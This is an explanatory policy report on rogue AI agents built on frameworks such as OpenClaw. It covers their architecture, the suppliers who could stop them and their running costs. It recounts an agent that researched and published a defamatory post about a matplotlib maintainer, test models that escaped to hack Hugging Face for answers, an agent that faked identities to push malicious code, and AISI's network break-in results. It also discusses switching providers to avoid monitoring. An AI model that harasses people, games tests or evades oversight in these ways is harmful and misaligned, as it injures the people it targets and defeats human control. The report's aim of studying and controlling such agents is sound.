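# Running rogue AI agents at scale: what it costs, what model providers can see, and which controls could limit it

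## What is a rogue agent, and what does it run on?

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through software tools, reads the results and continues. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a person to type something after each answer, an agent can browse websites, send email and run code for days or weeks, even if the person who started it rarely or never checks on it. A rogue agent is one that acts harmfully outside responsible human supervision. That can happen because its operator (the person or organisation that sets the agent up and keeps it running) intends the harm, because the operator has stopped paying attention, or because the agent has escaped the control of the people who built it.

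The language model is only one component of an agent. By itself, a model turns text into more text, with no memory from one request to the next, no way to open a web page and no clock. An agent framework is the software that adds these things. The best known is OpenClaw, which is free and open-source and was first published by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger in November 2025. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, noted that the project had more than 114,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub when it was two months old. By March 2026 it had 247,000, according to the UN University Campus Computing Centre's *The Lobster in the Machine*. Stars are a kind of bookmark, so these figures are a better measure of interest than of how many agents are running.

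Earlier frameworks mostly required users to write code, whereas OpenClaw takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp. Installing it still took some skill, and one of its maintainers warned that for people who could not use a command line it was "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely". Version 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, is easier to install. The installer now looks for a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, or a model already on the computer, and configures what it can by itself, as the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026).

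### One cycle of the loop

Suppose an operator tells an OpenClaw agent to watch a website for flats to rent and write to the landlords of suitable ones. *Agent loop*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, divides each run into stages that include intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution and persistence. This means the agent starts, reads its memory, calls the model, uses a tool, records the result and stops until the next run.

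The Gateway, a program that runs all the time, wakes the agent. Each machine runs one Gateway, which holds the connections to WhatsApp, Slack, Signal and other messaging services and can restart automatically if it stops, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*. A cycle starts when a message arrives, another web service sends a signal, or a timer fires. The timer belongs to a scheduler that runs in the Gateway, "not inside the model", according to OpenClaw's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*. The scheduler saves its jobs to disk so that they survive a restart. A newly configured agent starts with one job, a "Proactive check" that runs every 30 minutes by default. Earlier in 2026, this check was called "heartbeat" and took its instructions from the file HEARTBEAT.md, but the developers have since retired that arrangement, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*.

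Next the framework assembles the model's prompt, much of it from plain text files in a folder called the workspace. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes SOUL.md as holding the agent's persona, tone and boundaries, AGENTS.md its operating instructions, and MEMORY.md the facts worth keeping long term, while a new file each day holds running notes. The framework copies SOUL.md and AGENTS.md into the prompt at the start of every session. An agent's character comes more or less entirely from files like these and the model's training. Anyone with access to the folder can edit the files, and so can the agent, because its file tools work there by default.

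The framework then sends the whole package to a provider, a company that runs a model and sells access to it. It also sends an API key, a secret code that ties the request to a customer's account. Providers usually charge by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. The model works only from its training and the contents of the package. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, it replies with either text for the user or a structured request to run a particular tool with particular settings.

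In the example, the model first requests the listings page. The framework fetches the page, adds its contents to the conversation and calls the model again, which may then request to send an email. One cycle can therefore contain many calls. When Willison asked his own agent to list its tools, they included reading and editing files, running shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), searching the web and operating a browser. Running these tools is the step at which an agent can do damage, on the operator's computer or on somebody else's website, and it happens outside the provider's systems. The developers warn that the workspace folder is "not a hard sandbox" and that the agent's tools can reach the rest of the computer unless the operator turns isolation on.

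Finally, the framework saves a transcript, the model may add a line to the day's notes about which landlords it has emailed, and the run ends. The model does no work for this agent until the next run, so a provider receives a month of activity as many separate requests. A job's output can go to a chat channel, another web service or nowhere, according to OpenClaw's *Automations*, and a check that finds nothing new can end without a message. This is sensible in a household assistant, but it also means that an agent can work for weeks without its operator reading any of its output.

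The model is easy to replace because the memory, personality and schedule are all stored on the operator's machine. An operator can switch models by changing one setting or typing a short command into the chat. According to OpenClaw's *Models CLI*, the operator can also list fallback models, including ones from different companies, which the framework tries in order when the preferred model is unavailable. Each scheduled job can have its own model. FitzGerald (2026), in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*, welcomed this flexibility as a privacy protection, because no single company has a complete record of a user who rotates among providers, but it equally protects an operator with something to hide.

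### What an agent needs, and who supplies it

Security researchers usually divide an agent system into components to find where an attacker could get in. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), for instance, lists seven, from the messaging channels to the local machine. Five broader parts work better for identifying who could stop an agent, and they have to include accounts and money, which are not part of the software.

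| Part | What the agent gets from it | Who supplies it | What the supplier could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | The choice of each next action | A provider or a reseller, or the operator's own hardware | Inspect requests, suspend the account |
| Agent framework | Memory, tools, schedule | Open-source projects, software companies | Build in limits, logs and safer defaults |
| Machine | A place for the framework to run | The operator, or a cloud host | Shut down a rented machine |
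| Online accounts | A way to reach other people | Email, messaging, social media and code-sharing services | Verify, restrict or ban the account |
| Money | Payment for the other parts | The operator, through banks and payment firms | Check identity, cap or block payments |

Of the things a rogue agent runs on, model access offers the widest choice of suppliers. An operator can buy access directly from a provider or go through a router, a service that openly passes requests to many providers through one account. The operator can also use a relay, an unofficial reseller that passes requests through accounts the user does not hold. A further option is to download an open-weight model, whose files are available to copy, and run it on a home or rented computer. This avoids provider monitoring, in which a provider inspects requests, outputs and account data for misuse.

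Frameworks are nearly as replaceable. Nous Research, which makes a rival to OpenClaw, offers a tool that imports an OpenClaw agent's personality file, memories and skills. FitzGerald reports that Xiaomi, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI have all launched equivalents, and that Nvidia has built a product on top of OpenClaw. Agent-level controls are those attached to a single agent, such as its permissions, budget, logs or off switch. The framework is the obvious place to put them, but a limit built only into OpenClaw would bind only the people who kept using it. Government restrictions can also have limited reach. In March 2026 China moved to keep OpenClaw out of state agencies and state-owned companies, and in the same week Tencent announced a suite of products built on it, according to the UN University Campus Computing Centre.

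An agent can run on almost any machine. Willison ran his on a Mac. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a university study from Bau Lab, ran its agents on rented cloud machines, using a tool that starts each one with a single command. Shutting down the machine stops the agent, but not necessarily for good, because moving its workspace to a new computer only requires copying a folder and changing a line of configuration. Passwords, keys and transcripts are stored outside that folder and have to be handled separately.

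Accounts are harder to do without, because an agent uses them to reach people who never agreed to deal with it. The company that hosts an account can see its posts, messages or code, whichever model wrote them, but may not be able to tell that the account holder is a program. OpenClaw's users direct it through channels meant for conversation between people. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying autonomous agents, treats this design choice as a serious security matter. An agent identifier is a checkable label that an agent presents and that can be traced to its operator. It would help here if services required one.

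Most of this has to be paid for, so payment firms, hosts and providers can apply a know-your-customer check, which verifies who a customer is before the sale. Prices vary widely with the model and the workload. The operator may not have to fund the agent forever. The UN University essay describes an OpenClaw agent, Felix, that has brought in more than $100,000 without daily human oversight. The essay is enthusiastic and the figure is revenue, not profit, but an agent with an income could keep running after its operator loses interest.

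### Three senses of "rogue"

People use the word "rogue" loosely. In one paragraph of *Rogue AI*, Furze mentions an Australian gym-goer who lost a waitlist place to somebody else's AI assistant, an Asia-Pacific government that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents, and three AI labs whose models broke into other organisations' computers.

Researchers do not agree on a definition either. *Sapien* (2026), which proposes a policy engine for agents, defines a rogue action as a tool call that diverges from the user's intent. Some rogue actions result from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. Others happen without an attacker. For example, one browsing agent got a "not found" message, found the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. This definition excludes an agent that runs a scam as its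 user intended.

*The Shadow Self* (2026) instead defines loss of control as any action an agent takes, given the situation, the request and the available tools, that doesn't accord with human ethical norms. This definition includes the scammer's agent as a case of misuse, alongside cases of malfunction and misalignment. Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* uses an older and much narrower definition, which covers only autonomous systems that could do catastrophic harm. It would exclude the gym waitlist case and probably the personnel records case too.

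For policy, it is more useful to classify rogue agents by what the responsible human was doing. A malicious agent is one that its operator deployed to do harm. An unsupervised agent has an operator who does not want the harm, or has not thought about it, and is not watching. An assistant that a stranger has hijacked by prompt injection also counts as unsupervised, since its owner could still switch it off. An escaped agent has left its developer's control. Malicious and unsupervised agents are the main subject here because the parts needed to make one are already on general sale. Escapes are included as evidence of what current models do when nothing stops them.

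In the summer of 2026, a series of disclosures showed that models under test had attacked real organisations, but only one case involved a breakout, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and spent a weekend hacking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to their test. Some commentators objected to calling even this case "rogue", as Haggstrom notes in *Going rogue*. In other cases, a testing contractor had given the models internet access by mistake, or the UK's AI Security Institute had given it on purpose.

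In 122 test runs of seven models, the institute found 19 actions outside the intended scope, Scientific American reported. They occurred in 10 of the runs, and 17 of the 19 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent invented several identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code, which the maintainer rejected. The models in all these incidents lacked the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary products. The organisations took at least several days, and in some cases months, to detect the incidents even though they were running deliberate tests, so a hobbyist with an agent on a spare laptop is unlikely to notice sooner.

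### Four types of operator

A control that stops one kind of operator may not stop another. A careless operator means no harm, but may give an agent broad permissions, leave the default schedule running and stop reading the messages. Another may misconfigure the Gateway so that it is open to the public internet, which *ASTELD* describes as a frequent mistake. Safer defaults and a spending cap could help a good deal, because careless operators have no reason to remove them.

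An opportunistic operator wants something harmful, such as easy money or revenge, but will put only modest effort into getting it. They use an ordinary account and the tools that come with the framework, and may well give up when a provider closes the account. An outside observer may not be able to tell an opportunistic operator from a careless one. After the MJ Rathbun agent published an attack on a software maintainer in February 2026, Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might do such a thing unprompted, but added that an operator could just as easily have told it to.

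Determined operators have money, skill or patience, which they will use to get past barriers. They can spread work over several providers, run open-weight models on their own machines and replace accounts as they lose them. A control on these operators has to work even when they are trying to defeat it, and few controls on a framework that anyone can modify will meet that standard.

Some agents have no operator. The person who ran the agent may have lost interest, lost the password or died, but the agent keeps running as long as the Gateway restarts and the prepaid balance lasts. An agent might also copy itself somewhere new. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists autonomous replication, an agent's ability to create and maintain copies of itself independently, among the properties most relevant to loss of control, because it could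 carry an agent beyond its developer's infrastructure. An agent without an operator would still need a model, a machine and a way to pay for them. The companies that supply those things would have to stop it, because there would be nobody to warn, fine or sue.

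## What happened when an anonymous agent attacked a software maintainer?

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer who had rejected its code. The person running the agent has never given their name, but outsiders can check much of what happened because the agent worked in public on GitHub and Shambaugh spent the following days investigating it. The most important question, whether anyone told the agent to attack, remains open.

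### The refusal and the reply

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. It has about 130 million downloads a month, according to his first post on the incident, quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). Maintainers review code from strangers, and AI tools had brought them a surge of poor submissions. Matplotlib therefore required any new code to involve a person who could show that they understood the changes.

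The agent submitted a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. The change replaced one way of stacking columns of numbers with a faster one in three places. By the agent's own measurement, this cut the operation's time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, a 36% improvement. Willison noted that the task was labeled "Good first issue". Shambaugh explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four blog posts, that he had found the improvement himself and had spent more time writing it up than he would have needed to make it. The task was meant to give a new programmer practice, which an agent would not benefit from, so he closed the request. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having, so they would not have merged the code anyway.

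Within about two hours of submitting the code, the agent had looked up Shambaugh's past contributions, published a post of some 1,100 words about him on its own website and linked to it from the closed request. It also wrote under the request, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting Matplotlib." The post mainly accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy, because matplotlib had accepted a 25% speedup from him, and also called him prejudiced and insecure. Shambaugh complained that the agent had presented invented details as fact and searched the wider internet for personal information about him, according to The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026).

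Rathbun published a second post the same day, *Two Hours of War* (2026), a sort of work log that lists the attack under "Counterattack". The agent recorded "Research is weaponizable" as one of its lessons. The next steps it listed included watching whether Shambaugh "doubles down" and documenting future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors.

Several maintainers replied under the request. Tim Hoffmann urged the agent to behave and to try to understand the project's policy on AI. Shambaugh told it that the post was "a wholly inappropriate response", but that he would extend it grace. On Wednesday, 11 February, the agent published an apology that began "I crossed a line". The blogger DeepakNess quotes a passage in which the agent promised to do better about reading project policies before contributing. The agent then continued to offer code to other projects.

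### What the operator said

About six days after the attack, the operator posted an anonymous statement on the agent's blog, describing MJ Rathbun as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran on a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer walled off from the operator's files. This setup protected the operator's personal data from the agent but did not protect the people the agent dealt with.

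The operator told the agent to create and manage its own scheduled tasks, which prompted it to check for mentions on GitHub, look for projects, write code, open pull requests and answer comments. The operator also told it to blog frequently, so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages. In effect, the agent published its reports to the operator without anyone reviewing them first. The operator's messages were replies of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me". According to Shambaugh, the operator also switched between several models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

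When the agent reported that its post had been poorly received, the operator answered, "you should act more professional". The operator's statement apologizes to Shambaugh only conditionally: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize", as quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. It does not explain why the agent kept running for six days. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account was no longer active by the time he published his fourth post.

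The statement came with the agent's persona file, SOUL.md. The line "Your a scientific programming God!" appears near the top. Further down are instructions to have strong opinions, to champion free speech, and not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". The section headed "The Only Real Rule" reads: "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game."

Shambaugh was struck most by how ordinary this file was. Getting a model to behave badly usually takes jailbreaking, or writing elaborate prompts to get around its safety training, often with layers of role-play or strings of odd characters. The operator's file instead describes a character in plain English and never tells the agent to hurt anyone, so a provider looking for jailbreaks would have found little in it.

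"Unremarkable" is a bit generous, though, because the agent had been told to stand up to bullying humans and had a habit of publishing whatever was on its task list. To attack the maintainer, it only had to treat a routine refusal as bullying.

### Did the agent act alone?

Shambaugh, the target of the attack, gives 75% odds that the agent wrote and published it without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human posing as an AI wrote the post or prompted it by hand in a chat window. These are his personal estimates, but he lists his evidence for each.

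The best evidence that a program was responsible comes from GitHub's activity data. A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to extract the data, and Shambaugh found a continuous 59-hour block of activity, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, at regular intervals day and night. The pull request, the attack and the apology all fall within that block, with the attack eight hours in. Nobody keeps that up by hand, and the speed of the research and of two posts of around a thousand words each also suggests a program. If anything, 5% looks too high for the chance that a human was posing as an agent.

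The 59 hours are much weaker evidence against a directed attack. An operator can send instructions to an agent that is already running, and a five-word private message would leave no trace on GitHub. Much of Shambaugh's other evidence has the same limitation. For instance, the agent's posts have the usual marks of machine prose, while the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and the curly apostrophes of a word processor. This helps establish who wrote which text, but an agent following orders would have written in the same style.

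The agent later commented that its operator's guidance had come only after the incident. In the same discussion it appeared to claim that it had deployed itself, and Shambaugh advises against putting much weight on the agent's statements. An agent's account of its own past can be only as reliable as the notes in its folder. According to Shambaugh, the attack stayed online after the apology, which suggests that no operator was present, but The Register reported that someone or something had taken the post down. The agent's log shows that it created the post in two places, so the two accounts may concern different copies.

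There are also reasons to suspect the operator, who waited six days to come forward and did so anonymously. They have an obvious interest in playing down their part, and may have enjoyed the attention. A RATHBUN cryptocurrency appeared an hour or two after the story took off, although Shambaugh thinks it was probably created by unconnected opportunists. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* called such agents overhyped, pointing to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where much of the supposed AI behaviour was clearly human. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity there.

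It is still more likely that the agent acted on its own. It had the tools, standing instructions and disposition for the attack, and it attacked nobody else afterwards, which would be odd if a troll were directing it. But we have only the operator's word for several important claims: that nobody ordered the post or read it beforehand, that the operator's messages to the agent were so short, that the machine was sandboxed, and that the models came from several providers. The statement, as Shambaugh reproduces it, even includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing.

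The agent published its own copy of SOUL.md, which matches the operator's except that the last several lines are missing. The match is weak corroboration because the operator controlled the accounts that published both versions. It also doesn't show who wrote the file. Some lines have human spelling mistakes, while others look machine-written and may have come from the agent itself. The operator could not say when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added, but mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. Shambaugh's 75% estimate covers both a combative file written by the operator and one that gradually became combative through the agent's own edits, and he suspects a mixture of the two.

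The transcripts on the operator's machine and any records the providers kept may contain better evidence. Shambaugh appealed for the history of the SOUL.md file, but has no activity logs beyond GitHub's. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists both the operator and the underlying model as unidentified.

Shambaugh argues that whether the operator ordered the attack matters less than people think. Either someone has a cheap tool for harassment, or software attacks people who get in its way, and he finds neither reassuring. He is right from the target's point of view, but the difference matters a lot for prevention. An operator who never wanted the attack might well have accepted a default setting that held posts about named people for approval, whereas one who ordered it would have turned the setting off.

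### One person with a hundred agents

Shambaugh wrote that a bad actor could previously ruin a few people's lives at a time, but that one person with a hundred agents that gather information, add fake details and post the results "can affect thousands". His case shows that an agent with an ordinary configuration can research and publicly attack a private individual, but not how often this happens. Nobody knows how many agents were running at the time, or how many attacks went unnoticed because the target did not have a widely read blog.

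His estimate is cautious if we consider only how fast agents can write the posts. MJ Rathbun went from offering code to publishing an attack in about two hours. At that pace, one agent could produce twelve such posts a day, enough to attack a thousand people in about three months. A hundred agents could produce 1,200 a day.

A post needs readers to do much damage, and this case is a poor guide to how many a similar post would get. People read this one because an AI attacking a person was news, and because Shambaugh responded. Once such attacks are common, one posted on an unknown blog would probably get very little attention. How convincing the posts would be is also unclear. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog. That is an informal count of people who chose to comment, but it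 suggests that the post could persuade readers who had seen only one side. The attack did not get the agent's code accepted.

Obscurity might not protect the targets, though. If someone has little presence online, an attack could be among the first results when an employer searches for their name, and the employer may use software that summarises whatever it finds. Something similar happened to Shambaugh within days, when the technology site Ars Technica covered his story with quotations that an AI tool had made up. The site then retracted the article.

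He was also unusually well prepared. He recognised that his attacker was an agent, so he did not fear a violent stalker. He had already removed his personal details from data brokers' files, and he had hours to spare that day to write a reply. "The next thousand people won't be ready," he wrote. A hundred agents could publish attacks on thousands of people, but lasting harm on that scale would require search engines to show anonymous blogs prominently and employers and other readers to take them seriously. It is hard to tell from one well-prepared target how often that would happen.

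The other half of Shambaugh's argument is about accountability. He wrote that such attacks come with "zero traceability", which was accurate in his case. The Register emailed the Gmail address on the agent's GitHub account and had received no reply by publication. GitHub told The Register that its terms allow a "machine account" with a valid email address if the account holder takes responsibility for the account's actions. GitHub did not say whether the holder has to answer inquiries.

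The operator was anonymous to the public, but GitHub, the email service and any provider that took a payment may each have held details that could identify them. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and demographic but kept them private because he did not want a witch hunt. Someone planning a hundred attacks would presumably leave fewer clues.

### Who could have stopped it?

The operator knew about the trouble because the agent had reported it, and could have ended the experiment at any moment by shutting down the virtual machine. Shambaugh guesses that the operator was too interested in what would happen to stop it. A rule that the agent must ask before publishing would have let the operator review the post first, but the operator had told it to respond without asking.

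A model provider also had a chance to intervene. A model, either a company's or an open-weight one, received the research on Shambaugh and wrote the draft. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such things through their websites, though they might be more likely to accept a request for a protest against discrimination than a request for a smear. Despite the switching between providers, a single provider may have handled the whole attack, which took only about two hours. If that provider had then closed the account, the operator could have moved the agent to another provider.

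GitHub had more power over the agent than any other outsider. It hosted the code, the comments and the website, so suspending one account would have stopped nearly all of the agent's known public activity. GitHub does not appear to have suspended it. The case for suspension was weaker after the apology, because the agent went back to offering unwanted code, a nuisance maintainers know well. Shambaugh later asked GitHub not to delete the account, so that a public record would remain. GitHub could have kept that record and still stopped the activity by freezing the account.

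Matplotlib's maintainers could block the account from their own project, but the agent could still have posted on the blog and contributed to any other project. They could also reason with the agent. This worked better than one might expect, since the agent apologized soon after they replied, but nothing held it to its promises.

None of these people could reach the operator. In his third post, Shambaugh asked anyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. The account stopped being active only around the time the operator chose to come forward, and this is the only public sign that the agent was shut down. The folder containing the agent's memory and personality may still exist.

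## What does it cost to run one agent, or a thousand?

Nobody has published MJ Rathbun's bills, but anyone can estimate an agent's running costs from the prices that model providers post. For one month they come to:

> number of agents × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price + machine + accounts) + human attention

Input tokens are everything the framework sends to the model. Output tokens are everything the model writes, including any reasoning before the answer, and they currently cost four or five times as much as input tokens. Human attention is outside the brackets because the operator decides how much to give, and MJ Rathbun's operator gave very little.

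### One agent for a month

Suppose an agent runs every half hour, each time reading 20,000 tokens and writing 1,000. Twenty thousand tokens is about 15,000 words, enough for a persona file, the agent's notes and a few web pages. In a 30-day month the agent runs 1,440 times, reading 28.8 million tokens and writing 1.44 million.

Two of the strongest public models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, each cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*; Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). At those prices, the agent's input costs $230.40 a month and its output $57.60, for a total of $288.

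DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is far cheaper. *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price*, by the blogger DeepakNess, lists $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output, and double that at peak times. Peak times covered seven hours of each weekday in early September, according to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. If those hours still apply, an agent that worked straight through them would cost about $6.26 a month. Operators can also get low prices without using an open-weight model. OpenAI charges $0.10 and $0.50 for its small GPT-6 Luna, according to Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026).

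| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One agent, per month | A thousand agents, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $3.60 | $3,600 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.15 (peak $0.30) | $0.60 (peak $1.20) | $6.26 | $6,260 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $72 | $72,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $288 | $288,000 |

These are list prices for the model alone, and some relays charge less. An operator who runs an open-weight model at home pays for hardware and electricity instead of tokens.

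Caching can cut the bill when a prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, because the provider can reuse some of its earlier work and charge less for the repeated part. For GPT-6.2 Astra, repeated text costs $0.40 per million tokens instead of $8. Much of an agent's prompt is the same every time, because the framework copies in the same persona and instructions. If half of the 20,000 tokens came from the cache, the monthly bill would fall from $288 to about $179. This only works if the provider still has the text cached half an hour later.

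When the model runs elsewhere, the framework needs little computing power, so a small server rented for a few dollars a month is enough. For an agent on a cheap model, the server could cost as much as the model. A new email account is usually free, but one that other people and services trust usually is not.

### A thousand agents for a month

Model fees rise in proportion to the number of agents, but limits on simultaneous requests need not prevent someone from running a thousand. In early September, DeepSeek allowed one customer 2,500 simultaneous requests to its Flash model. A thousand agents that each wake every half hour and make one request would together make about one request every two seconds. If each request took 30 seconds to answer, only about 17 would be in progress at once, so the whole fleet could run through a single account.

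DeepSeek deducts its fees from a prepaid balance, which loosely limits how long an agent can keep running after its operator loses interest. A balance of $100 would run the example agent for about 16 months on V4.1 Flash, or ten days at the frontier price.

Human supervision of a thousand agents can cost more than the model they run on. If an operator spent one minute a day on each agent, the work would take nearly 17 hours a day, or 500 hours a month. At $20 an hour, that is $10,000 a month, compared with the $6,260 DeepSeek would charge for the model. As models get cheaper, supervision takes up a larger share of the budget, and an operator who wants to save money will cut it first. An operator could therefore end up with a thousand unsupervised agents without any malicious intent.

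The operator could also hand the supervision to another agent. Anthropic found in its own tests that Claude Fable 5.2 could coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand. The operator would then read one set of reports instead of a thousand, but would depend on the lead agent to mention anything that went wrong.

### How fast prices are falling

The answer depends on what one holds fixed. A 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, held ability fixed. It measured how quickly the price fell for matching scores that leading models had reached on six benchmarks over three years. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 each year. For other scores, the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900. The steepest falls were the most recent, and Epoch AI was unsure that they would continue.

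At the slowest of these rates, the $288 agent would cost $32 a year later with no loss of ability, and at the 40-fold rate it would cost $7.20.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracks the price of tokens instead, using data on several hundred models sold through the router OpenRouter, along with other records. Token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. The price of economy models halved every 1.10 years and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years. These rates are much slower than Epoch AI's, presumably because each year's economy models are also much more capable than the last year's, and the price per token doesn't reflect that improvement.

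Prices can fall abruptly. In September 2026, DeepSeek announced that it would send all V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash, at the new model's price, after finding that the smaller model beat V4 Pro on performance, cost and speed (TechNode, 2026). That cut the example agent's monthly bill from about $26 to about $6 without the customer having to do anything. DeepSeek (2026) credited a more efficient architecture. However, DeepSeek had raised its prices the month before, according to DeepakNess.

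An operator who always uses the best model saves less. Prices for the flagship models of both OpenAI and Anthropic fell from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40 during 2026, which cuts the example agent's monthly cost by 20%, from $360 to $288. The newer models can also do more.

### What pushes costs up

The example agent makes one call to the model each time it wakes. Real agents often make many, and the framework resends the whole conversation with every call. Suppose a run takes ten calls, the first prompt holds 20,000 tokens, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of web pages and results. The ten prompts then total 290,000 tokens, over fourteen times as many as the single call. Without caching, the input would cost $2.32 on GPT-6.2 Astra instead of 16 cents. With perfect caching, it would cost about 40 cents, or about $580 a month on the same schedule. The amount of repeated text grows roughly with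 the square of the number of steps, so long tasks cost disproportionately more than short ones.

Models can also use more tokens thinking. Willison tests new models by asking for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost about 12 cents at the "high" effort setting and 89 cents at the maximum. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, cost more per token, but its maximum-effort drawing cost 63 cents, so the newer model must have used a lot more tokens.

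The price of a token is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a finished job. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 cost the same per token, yet on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher at 5% of the cost. That comparison is OpenAI's, as reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), and Fable's result leaves out nine tasks that used a fallback model. GPT-6.2 Astra also beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points at less than a third of the cost, a much larger saving than the 20% cut in token prices can explain. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasizes that the new models need fewer output tokens. On coding, the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost, so an operator may gain very little by paying for the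 top model.

An operator also pays for failed attempts. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, the average cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by that chance. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy hacking challenges, 30% on medium, 39% on hard and 0% on "elite" ones, all involving real software and hardware. At 30%, an operator would pay for an average of 3.3 attempts per success. But each rate covers a set of different challenges, and a model may solve some of them every time and others never, so this average may not apply to a particular challenge. Retrying a challenge the model never solves would add to the cost without producing a success.

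The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the cost of running models is a lasting burden because someone pays it on every use. In a reply, Epoch AI agreed that letting a model work longer is often an efficient way to get a task done, but thought the burden might not last because the price of any given ability keeps falling. Both points can be right for rogue agents. An operator who sends the same kind of message every month will pay less over time, while one who moves on to harder targets whenever a better model appears may keep spending the same amount.

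### The $168 break-in

The best measured price for a dangerous task comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's earlier test networks each contained a weak route for models to find, but Zero Energy had "no deliberately planted route to compromise", according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

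The agents started with a connection to the network but no login for the company's Windows systems, and had to gain administrative control of its research division. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they received no help beyond that goal. They formed and tested hypotheses about the network's defences and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier tests.

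GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the UK's hardest cyber test. The median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra, released about two months earlier, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the test to hold for a lot longer.

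Both successful models cost between $10 and $11 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. Caching also reduced the cost. At list prices, 73.1 million tokens of fresh input would have cost $585, so at least three quarters of the tokens were probably repeated text billed at the cached rate.

The test conditions favoured the attacker in several ways:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions of the models.
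- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team and no AI system responding to the attack.
- A mistake in the router's configuration let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.
- One set of Windows security features was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

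The absence of defenders may matter most. An attack that lasts 15 hours gives a security team a fair chance to notice it, and an agent that had to stay hidden would probably need to work more slowly or start again after being shut out. The network was also small and lacked real users, ageing equipment and the cloud services that most organisations rely on. Zorz notes that AISI called such a network unusual. It is unclear whether a typical company would be harder to attack, because old equipment and careless users create openings. The goal was also narrow, since the agents only had to obtain one administrator credential and did not have to steal anything or get paid for it.

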